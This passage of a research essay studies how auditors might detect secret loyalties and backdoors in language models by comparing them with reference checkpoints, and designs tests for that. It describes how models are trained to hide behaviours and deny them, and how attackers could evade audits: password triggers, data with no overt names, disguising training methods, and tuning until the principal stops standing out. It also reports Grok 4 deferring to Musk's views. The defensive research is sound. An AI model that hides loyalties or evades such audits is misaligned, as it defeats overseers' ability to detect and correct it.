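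An experiment on two of the Qwen2.5 backdoors supports the advice to use a close ancestor as the reference. The Qwen reference was replaced with a Llama 3.1 model, with a linear map added because the two models' activations have different dimensions. The z-scores of prompts that set off the backdoors fell from 10.4 to 3.0 and from 7.7 to 4.0. For one backdoor, the ten highest-ranked groups no longer included a relevant one.

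A high rank can also be noise. A further experiment scored 512 short texts that the Harry Potter model wrote with no prompt. Only one text, a question about the title of the fourth book, concerned the trigger's subject, and it ranked second, behind the number 13427. An auditor ranking names should likewise expect a few meaningless entries near the top.

The experiment has other limits. Haselhorst and colleagues placed a few of the 518 groups close to the triggers by hand, so the ranking relied partly on prior knowledge. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion weights. A preliminary test on the Harry Potter model suggests that an attacker who knows about the method would struggle to suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor, but the test has not been repeated on other behaviours.

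The method also assumes that the hidden behaviour is narrow. If a model favours its principal in many everyday conversations, some of the 10,000 ordinary prompts will elicit this, the reference will learn it too, and the difference between the models will shrink. An auditor could try to avoid this by matching the models on text that mentions none of her candidates and then comparing how they represent the names. This would remove many general effects of later training while leaving changes specific to a name. However, a reference that has seen few names during matching might match the audited model less closely on innocent names, which would add noise to every score. Nobody seems to have tested this version.

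### Comparing weights and next-word scores

An auditor who has both models can also compare their weights or outputs directly. The main tests of this use AuditBench, the set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. To build it, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 behaviours. One behaviour is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The four versions combine two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and the other half from 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it.

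In the original tests, an automated investigator had to identify each behaviour and could submit ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generates many varied text openings for the model to continue. The logit lens helped little. But the investigator used it only on the suspect model, with generic questions, so this result is weak evidence about how well it would work to compare the readings for one name in two models.

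*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds two methods that use a reference. The first compares weights. For each weight matrix, the auditor subtracts the reference's values from the suspect's and factors the difference by singular value decomposition into a sum of simple matrices:

$$W_S-W_R=\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top+\sigma_2u_2v_2^\top+\cdots,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\cdots .$$

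Each term takes the input's component along one direction $v_i$, scales it by $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along one direction $u_i$. The auditor keeps only the strongest term, adds it to the reference's weights and questions the resulting model about its habits. The auditor hopes that the strongest term contains the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones contain the effects of training the model not to disclose it. The truncated model would then have the behaviour and disclose it when questioned.

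In *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a post on the same method, an investigator based on GPT-5 read the truncated models' answers to 15 general questions and made ten guesses about each model. Its success rate was 85% to 98% for the models trained on documents and 18% to 38% for those trained on conversations. The post suggests that the gap is partly because the documents taught the models to describe their own behaviour. The document-trained models confessed 59% of the time before any training against confession, compared with 10.5% for the conversation-trained ones.

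The lower range is probably the better guide to secret loyalties, since an attacker can teach by example and has no reason to include documents that describe the loyalty. The higher range is also a smaller advance than it seems, because the best tool in the original AuditBench tests already identified 83% to 87% of behaviours in document-trained models without needing a reference, and with a weaker investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5.

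These success rates pool all 14 behaviours, so they do not show how well the method worked on the models with a loyalty to Russia. The post reports that the method did worst on behaviours that appear only in particular contexts, and best on overt ones such as deferring to the user. A preference that surfaces in policy discussions seems closer to the context-dependent kind. The method also struggled with a model that had learned many things, as a real suspect model usually has since its reference checkpoint. The strongest term revealed none of the 52 biases that model was trained to exploit, and keeping two or three terms revealed three.

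The paper's second method, *adversarial decoding*, amplifies the differences between the suspect's logits and the reference's as the suspect generates text. This makes words that the suspect would normally be very unlikely to produce more likely to appear. According to the paper, the method performed about as well as comparing weights. It also worked when the reference was a model prompted to behave safely instead of the base model.

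Because neither method uses a list of names, the model or its amplified output could directly reveal a principal whom nobody thought to list. If both methods fail, the auditor learns nothing about which names to investigate. Comparing names at least gives her a ranking to work through, even when the model never mentions the loyalty.

### Models that favour a named entity

AuditBench has only one loyalty, so it cannot show whether a method works for principals of different kinds. For *Phantom Transfer*, a study motivated by secret loyalties, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made models that covertly favour Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They also tried 30 public figures as targets, including scientists, athletes and world leaders, in Gemma 3 models of three sizes. For comparison, they trained clean models on similar data without the planted sentiment. When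 asked to name their favourite leader or country, for example, most of the altered models often chose the target, while the clean models hardly ever did.

They then audited four models with a planted sentiment towards Reagan. They asked each model questions such as what its favourite thing was and where its loyalty lay, and had GPT-5 judge whether something was wrong with the answers. The control was a Gemma 3 model without the sentiment.

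| Audited model | GPT-5 judged that something was off | GPT-5's explanation mentioned Reagan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Control | 30% | 0% |

The questions reliably raised suspicion but often did not identify Reagan. They also raised suspicion about the control in 30% of cases. The longer conversations with Petri hardly distinguished the models from the control. On Petri's ten-point scale for whether a model needs attention, the four models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 with the default instructions, and the control scored 6.4.

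The audits did worse on models with a conditional sentiment, which favour Catholicism mainly when the user mentions Reagan. Direct questions raised suspicion in 80% of cases for Gemma 3 but in at most 20% for the other three, compared with 10% for the control. None of the explanations mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

So an auditor who relied on these techniques might know that something was wrong with a model without knowing whom it favoured. A ranking of names could provide that information. Draganov and colleagues list comparing activations before and after fine-tuning as a promising defence, but their audits do not include such a comparison. Their models are probably relatively easy cases for this method, because they openly express a preference when asked for a favourite. Finding Reagan would also be evidence only that the method detects planted sentiment, not loyalty in general.

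Two of their observations affect how to judge the comparison when testing it on such models. The models that favoured Catholicism or Stalin often named related entities too, such as Christianity, so a method that ranks Christianity first and Catholicism fifth may still be roughly right. The strength of the sentiment also varied unpredictably among the 30 public figures, so missing someone the model never came to favour should not count as a failure of the method.

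### Designing a full test

In a convincing test of the whole method, the auditors would not know which models were loyal or to whom. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a small precedent with convolutional networks, a type of neural network used mainly for images. One team trains two similar networks, one with a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team tries to identify the compromised one. For secret loyalties, the first team would draw principals at random from a list of 5,000 names and train a loyal model for each. The second team would receive the reference, the list and a mixture of loyal and innocent models, without knowing how many were loyal. It would have to fix its sentences, layer and main score in advance. The principals should be drawn at random because researchers might otherwise choose famous ones, and the method might work better or worse on famous names.

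The first team also has to confirm that each loyal model behaves loyally before the audit. In *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents*, automated agents compared a model trained to have a secret behaviour with its base model and found differences, but not the intended behaviour. The post attributes this failure to the model organism rather than the agents. Checking the model's behaviour beforehand would have prevented doubt about which was at fault.

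Each loyal model needs a matched control that was trained on text that mentions the same principal equally often and in equally varied contexts, but that learned no loyalty. 2vane's LoyalLens project includes such a control for a fictional principal. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses five pairs of models that differ only in whether they have a hidden behaviour. In that paper, fine-tuning a small part of each model brought out the behaviour more in the models that already had it.

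The test also needs clean models, whose later training did not single out any candidate. All the models, loyal or not, should receive the same realistic mixture of chat examples and recent news, because an audit is easy if only the representation of the principal's name has changed. The invented results below show why both kinds of control are necessary. Each figure is the share of models in which the principal ranks among the top 20 of 5,000 names.

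| Loyal models | Matched controls | Clean models | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0% | The method detects the loyalty |
| 90% | 85% | 0% | The method detects training that mentions the principal |
| 90% | 85% | 80% | The name moves a lot in any training |
| 5% | 5% | 0% | The method mostly misses the loyalty |

For the clean models and the matched controls, "the principal" means the actor assigned to the corresponding loyal model.

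A randomly chosen name would be in the top 20 only 0.4% of the time, so a fairly small number of models is enough to show that the method does better than guessing. Measuring how much better requires more models. A reasonable design would use 20 principals and train three loyal models for each, with different random seeds and orders of the training examples. Adding 60 matched controls and 60 clean models brings the total to 180. The three models for one principal will tend to give similar results, so they show whether a rank is stable but do not count as three independent principals. Computing all the entity vectors would mean processing about 540 million tokens, or 3 million per model, which is manageable for models with a few billion weights. Training the models would take most of the work.

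The results should include the principal's rank in every loyal model, not just the share of successes. A rank of 30th out of 5,000 is useful to an auditor who can run behavioural tests on 50 names, but not to one who can test only ten. Recording how many of the principal's close associates rank above him would also help, because a cluster of party colleagues could lead an investigator to him.

False alarms need to be counted separately, so the second team needs a rule for declaring that a model has no suspicious name. If that rule raises no alarms in 20 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). With no alarms in 59 clean models, the limit falls just below 5%. The designers should also report how often the rule flags the matched controls, which are harder cases and perhaps closer to what an auditor sees in practice.

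One successful run under easy conditions would be weak evidence for the method, so the experiments should use a range of loyal models. Some should favour their principals in many conversations and others only under narrow conditions. Some principals should be companies or states, and some should be obscure people about whom the reference model has little information. The share of loyalty examples in the training data should also vary, because mixing in unrelated text greatly weakened the signal in tests of the Activation Difference Lens.

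The second team should also try a simpler method on the same models. The team could ask the suspect and the reference to describe each of the 5,000 actors, have another model rate how favourable the descriptions are, and rank the names by the change in rating from the reference to the suspect. This resembles Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's defence but adds a clean reference. It takes more computation per name because the models have to write text, but it doesn't depend on a choice of layer or on a probe that may fail in the suspect. If it ranks the principals as high as comparing activations does, an auditor has little reason to examine the models' internals for this purpose.

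## What an unusual shift does and does not show about loyalty

Suppose the invented company Acme ranks first among 5,000 names, and none of the innocent training runs moved its name as far. The auditor would like to conclude that someone trained the model to serve Acme. That conclusion depends on five claims:

1. A loyal model has to represent its principal differently from other actors.
2. Training that installs the loyalty changes what the model computes at the principal's name or soon after it.
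3. That change is larger than the changes innocent training makes at other names.
4. The principal is on the auditor's list.
5. Loyalty explains such a change better than anything else does.

If any of claims 1 to 4 is false for a particular model, the comparison can miss a real loyalty. If claim 5 is false, the comparison can also flag a model that has no hidden loyalty.

### Whether a loyalty has to show at the name

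In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Joe Kwon argues that a model loyal to X "must, in some form, represent X distinctly from other actors" and give X's interests special status. For example, a model that processed Acme and a rival company identically could not favour Acme.

This is hard to dispute, but the method also needs the model's representation of Acme to have changed. The reference model already represents Acme differently from its rivals, because it knows what each company makes and who runs it. A commenter on the essay gives a reason why the representation might not change much. A capable model already knows who the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a secret supporter would behave, so a prompt could make the model loyal without any training. Kwon agreed that the model has this knowledge, but replied that an attacker who works through training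 data still has to create a robust disposition to act on it.

That disposition could be somewhere other than the name. An official who takes a bribe from a company may learn nothing new about it and only handle its bids differently. Suppose a model's preference for a supplier is $q\cdot g$, where $q$ measures how strongly the activation at the supplier's name indicates Acme, and $g$ is a setting in the later layers. In both models, $q$ is 1 for Acme and 0 for every other company. If training raises $g$ from 0 to 1, the model starts to prefer Acme even though no entity vector has moved. The auditor would find no difference at the name, but might find one at a later token, where the model compares the bids.

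Some fine-tuning does seem to work through a general setting of this kind. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that draw surprisingly broad conclusions from facts scattered through their training data. In many cases, LoRA fine-tuning had essentially added one constant vector to the activations, whatever the text. Adding such a vector was enough to produce even a backdoor, even though a backdoor seems to require different processing with and without the trigger. If a loyalty worked this way, every name would receive the same vector, and subtracting the common shift would remove that vector from all of them, including the principal's. This is another reason to decode the common shift before discarding it.

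Narrow loyalties may be harder still to find. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes specific principals as a starting point for defenders. But Kwon, Lamerton and their co-authors say in their research agenda that a loyalty based on a direct association with a trigger may leave a smaller trace. An experiment by Lamerton and Roger suggests why. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer the phrase "I'm getting fed up with this sunset" with "I love" and a politician's name. It did so every time after fewer than 900 training examples, whereas their conditional loyalty needed about 60,000. The model can produce a fixed sentence without using any information about what the politician wants. Lamerton and Roger did not measure activations, but there is little reason to expect this training to have much effect on how the model represents the politician's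 name in neutral sentences.

### Passwords and offices

A password can hide a broad loyalty too. Kwon expects a loyal model to check many inputs for a chance to help its principal, which might leave traces even when the model doesn't act. But if the loyalty needs a password, those traces may appear only after someone enters it.

A password can also identify the principal. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay that compares secret loyalties with other hidden goals, points out that a model may have to check whose instructions it is receiving. An attacker could train a model to obey anyone who supplies a certain string, without ever mentioning a name, in which case no list of names would help find the loyalty.

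The same essay gives the US presidency as an example of a principal that is an office. Suppose an attacker trains a model to favour "the president" without naming anyone. The model's representation of the title would probably shift most, and that of the current president's name might shift with it. An election doesn't change the model's weights, but if a prompt mentions who won, the model may start to favour the winner. The auditor's ranking would still point to the predecessor, since the representation of the winner's name never shifted. She can test for this by telling the model that a different person has taken office and checking whom it favours.

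### How visible a loyalty is depends on the training

Even if a loyalty does change how a model represents the principal's name, the change may be too small to stand out. Its size may depend on more than the strength of the loyalty. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested for other factors by holding the strength of a behaviour roughly constant. They gave small OLMo and Gemma models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian dishes whenever food comes up. They installed each quirk with seven training methods, adjusting the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. Then they tried to identify the quirk from the models' activations, mostly on unrelated prompts.

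Their success depended heavily on the training method. One of their tools was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It did worst or nearly worst on the most realistically trained models, for which the researchers had built the quirk into a stage of the developer's own training process. The researchers also trained fresh models from a different family on the quirky models' answers. The fresh models learned the quirks, but the oracle identified those quirks only 16% of the time on average, compared with 41% for models of the same architecture trained on the quirks directly.

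An attacker could use either technique. These experiments did not measure how far a particular name's representation moves, so they don't show how well comparing names would work. But they make it unsafe to assume that a strong loyalty will be obvious inside the model. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data was a less dependable disguise than the experiments by Minder and colleagues suggested. It lowered the oracle's accuracy substantially in only two of eight comparisons and raised it in two others. Changing the order of the training examples also made little difference, although Szablewski and colleagues tested this only for a quirk that was already hard to identify.

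The principal also has to be on the list, and it is easy to forget that the principal could be an AI system. *AI Integrity* (2026) includes misaligned AI systems among the possible attackers because they could have direct access to training infrastructure and data. For example, an AI system that helps train its successor could make the successor loyal to itself. The auditor should therefore add the names of AI models to her list, although these names are likely to move for innocent reasons as well.

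### Innocent reasons for a name to stand out

A measurable difference between two models is weak evidence of anything in particular. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that a probe almost perfectly separated models fine-tuned to be honest from models fine-tuned to be dishonest. A probe also separated two models fine-tuned on data unrelated to honesty, with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. The rank of a name's shift among thousands is more informative, because the same training affected every name. But a name can also rank high for reasons other than loyalty.

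A politician's vector may shift because she took office between the two checkpoints. If a deputy minister has become prime minister, the suspect model has learned to associate her with summits, decrees and official statements, which may move her vector towards authority and trust. Earlier checkpoints cannot show that this is normal for her, because they predate her promotion. The auditor can compare her shift with those of people who took similar offices in other countries at about the same time. The auditor can also subtract the average vector for deputy ministers from the average for prime ministers in the reference model, and remove the part of the politician's shift that lies along this direction. If a large shift remains, her new job does not easily explain it.

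A company that has been through a scandal may also move a long way, but usually towards a less favourable evaluation, so a fall in its valence score makes loyalty a less likely explanation. An unusually small shift can be a sign of loyalty too. Suppose six companies were caught in similar frauds, and five of their valence scores fell by between 0.8 and 1.1 while Acme's fell by only 0.1. Someone may have trained the model to excuse Acme. A ranking by distance would put Acme near the bottom, so the auditor would notice this only if she looked for names that had moved less than she would expect from the news.

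The names of the model's developer and products are likely outliers in any assistant, because its training teaches it who made it. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to play "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", a fictional assistant and company. "Nexus Research" would presumably rank high in a comparison with the original Llama model, whatever hidden behaviour the trained model had. But the auditor cannot ignore such names, because executives and engineers at the developer are among the people best placed to install a loyalty. She can check how far the same names shifted when the developer trained its previous assistant. She can also look for differences within the company, such as a chief executive whose name has shifted much further than the company's.

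Safety training may single out dictators, terrorists and candidates in current elections, because developers teach models to treat such subjects with care. This may be why Haselhorst and colleagues found that sensitive Chinese topics stood out after Qwen's ordinary instruction tuning. If many names in one category have moved in a similar direction, a shared policy is a more likely explanation than a loyalty to one of them. But an attacker's training can produce a similar pattern. Lamerton and Roger made the loyalty they trained precise by including conversations in which the model refuses requests that would benefit a different politician. Those politicians' names may have moved too, so a rival of the principal could rank first.

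### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

Grok 4 gave Elon Musk's views special weight, apparently without anyone intending it. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this behaviour on his first attempt in July 2025 (Willison 2025, *Grok*). He asked for a one-word answer on whom the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model searched for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it searched more widely and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

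Willison got the model to repeat its standing instructions, which did not mention Musk. He guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and had connected the two facts. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July, saying that when someone asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI said this was not "the desired policy" and promised to fix the underlying model. In the meantime, xAI added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

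Apparently no one has published a comparison of how Grok 4 and an earlier checkpoint represent Musk's name. If xAI's explanation is right, the behaviour needed only ordinary knowledge about the company's owner and a habit of looking for the company's view. Musk's name might not have stood out in such a comparison. If it had, that could have been because training taught the model who owned its developer.

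The temporary fix shows the limits of the method. It changed an instruction and left the weights as they were, so an auditor who ran her neutral sentences without the instructions would have got identical entity vectors before and after the fix, even if it had stopped the searches completely.

She also could not have learned from the vectors whether anyone had meant the model to consult Musk. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests several ways a model could become loyal to its developer's chief executive by accident. For example, a model that knows who created it might adopt the goal of serving them because that goal is simple. If such accidents are common, a deliberate loyalty is easier to pass off as one. The essay also argues that the more prominent the principal is in the training data, the less a loyalty suggests that someone intended it.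 A strong preference for a little-known engineer with access to the training process would be much harder to explain as an accident.

### Following up a flagged name

The auditor can start by testing whether the name affects the model's decisions. She writes cases in which something is at stake, such as a contract, a safety inspection or a leaked document, and runs each case twice, once with Acme and once with a matched company in its place. She also runs both versions through the reference model, which may already have preferred Acme for harmless reasons. In an invented example with 1,000 procurement cases, the models choose the named company this often:

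| Model | With Acme | With the matched company |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 70% | 50% |
| Reference | 62% | 50% |

Acme's advantage is 20 percentage points in the suspect model and 12 in the reference model, so the later training added 8 points. If the results are independent, the standard error is about 3 points, and chance would rarely produce so large a difference. With only 100 cases, the standard error would be about 10 points, and an 8-point difference could easily be due to chance.

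Lamerton and Roger tried a version of this by replacing the principal with four other politicians. When the auditor knew the activating conditions, their questioning techniques detected the loyalty in 18% of responses for the true principal and 4% to 8% for the others. In the longer Petri conversations, three of four scores also distinguished the principal from the others. But when the auditor knew the principal and not the conditions, the Petri scores showed no meaningful difference. A swap test can therefore confirm a preference more easily than it can rule one out. If Acme's advantage also grows with the value of the contract, as in 2vane's measure of stakes, the model is probably doing more than expressing a preference for the company, though the test would not show that anyone intended this.

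The next step is to find out whether the shift at the name causes the preference. The auditor repeats the procurement cases and subtracts Acme's adjusted shift $a(e)$ from the suspect's activation at the name, at the layer where she measured it. The later layers then continue from the altered activation. She also adds the same shift to the reference model's activation at the name. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) describes a related procedure for whole models, which extracts the main direction of the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base and adds it back to see whether it reproduces the fine-tuned behaviour. For a single name, the possible results are these:

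| Removing the shift from the suspect | Adding it to the reference | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The preference disappears | The preference appears | The change at the name largely accounts for the preference |
| The preference disappears | Nothing happens | The change at the name matters, but only together with other changes in the suspect |
| Nothing happens | The preference appears | The change can cause the preference, but the suspect also has another route to it |
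| Nothing happens | Nothing happens | The preference, if there is one, comes from somewhere else |

The auditor needs controls for this test, because changing activations can itself alter the model's behavior. In AuditBench, giving the investigator a tool that steered models towards honesty lowered its success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The auditor should therefore repeat the test with other companies' adjusted shifts, scaled to the same length. Even a clear result would show only that the change in activations at the company's name affects the model's decisions. It would not establish loyalty, because the model may also award more contracts to a company that has become more famous.

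Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, mainly from the training data and the records of who changed it. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random conversations from their training data were. Of the conversations with the highest rating, 5 of 7 were poisoned when poisoned examples made up 12.5% of the data, 3 of 5 when they made up 6.25%, and 1 of 3 when they made up about 3.1%. A real attacker might poison a far smaller share. If 1,000 of 10 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has only about a 1% chance of including a poisoned one. A flagged name makes the data much easier to search. If the name is Acme and 5,000 documents mention it, including all the poisoned ones, a random sample of 100 from those 5,000 would contain about 20 poisoned documents.

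The auditor would look for unusually one-sided documents, many documents from the same source, and examples in which an assistant quietly helps Acme at a user's expense. The source of these documents may help narrow down who the attacker is. According to *AI Integrity*, insiders have direct access to the training data, while terrorists would probably have to poison public datasets. Finding the data can also establish what the loyalty is. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* cites an earlier auditing exercise in which investigators identified a model's hidden goal after finding the documents that had implanted it.

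A search that finds nothing does not rule out a loyalty to Acme. The commenter on Kwon's essay mentions an experiment in which researchers taught a model to answer as Adolf Hitler by training it on harmless biographical details, such as the name of his dog, without using his name. The auditor should therefore also search for Acme's products, founders and addresses. Even this wider search may miss a loyalty. According to Kwon's essay, Draganov and colleagues removed every overt reference to the United Kingdom from the training data in the Phantom Transfer experiments, and the resulting models still favoured the country. Using a judge that had been told exactly how the attack worked did not prevent this.

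### What an empty result means

Most comparisons will probably flag nothing, and it is tempting to treat this as a clean bill of health. How much it is worth depends on how often the method would find a loyalty that exists. Nobody knows this figure, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 2% of models have a secret loyalty. In a loyal model, the principal has an 80% chance of being on the list. If it is on the list, the loyalty has a 50% chance of changing its name, and if the name has changed, the change has a 50% chance of standing out. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance of finding the principal. Suppose also that the method flags an innocent name in 5% of clean models. For 1,000 models, leaving aside loyal ones where it flags the wrong name, the results would be:

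| | Name flagged | Nothing flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal models | 4 | 16 |
| Clean models | 49 | 931 |

Of the 947 models with an empty result, 16 are loyal, so an empty result lowers the probability of a loyalty from 2% to 1.7%. If the auditor had specific reasons for suspicion and started at 20%, an empty result would lower the probability only to about 17%. A method that found 90% of principals would lower it from 2% to about 0.2%.

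A flagged name is also weaker evidence than it seems, because only 4 of the 53 flagged models, or about 8%, are loyal. Follow-up tests can raise that share considerably. If a swap test confirms 60% of the real loyalties and 5% of the false alarms, about 2.4 loyal models and 2.5 clean ones remain, so each remaining model has about an even chance of being loyal.

An auditor can replace some of these guesses with measurements by planting loyalties in copies of the reference model and counting how many she finds. She should plant them with several training methods, because Szablewski and colleagues' results varied so much between methods. She should also run the whole audit each time, including the step where people or agents interpret the results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced good evidence on their own often didn't help their automated investigator. It sometimes failed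 to use the tools or couldn't tell the evidence from noise.

Tests on planted loyalties don't show how well the method works against an attacker who knows it. That attacker can run the same comparison before handing over the model and keep adjusting the training until the principal no longer stands out. If this reduces the chance of a flag to 5%, the same as for a clean model, the absence of a flag leaves the probability of a loyalty unchanged at 2%.
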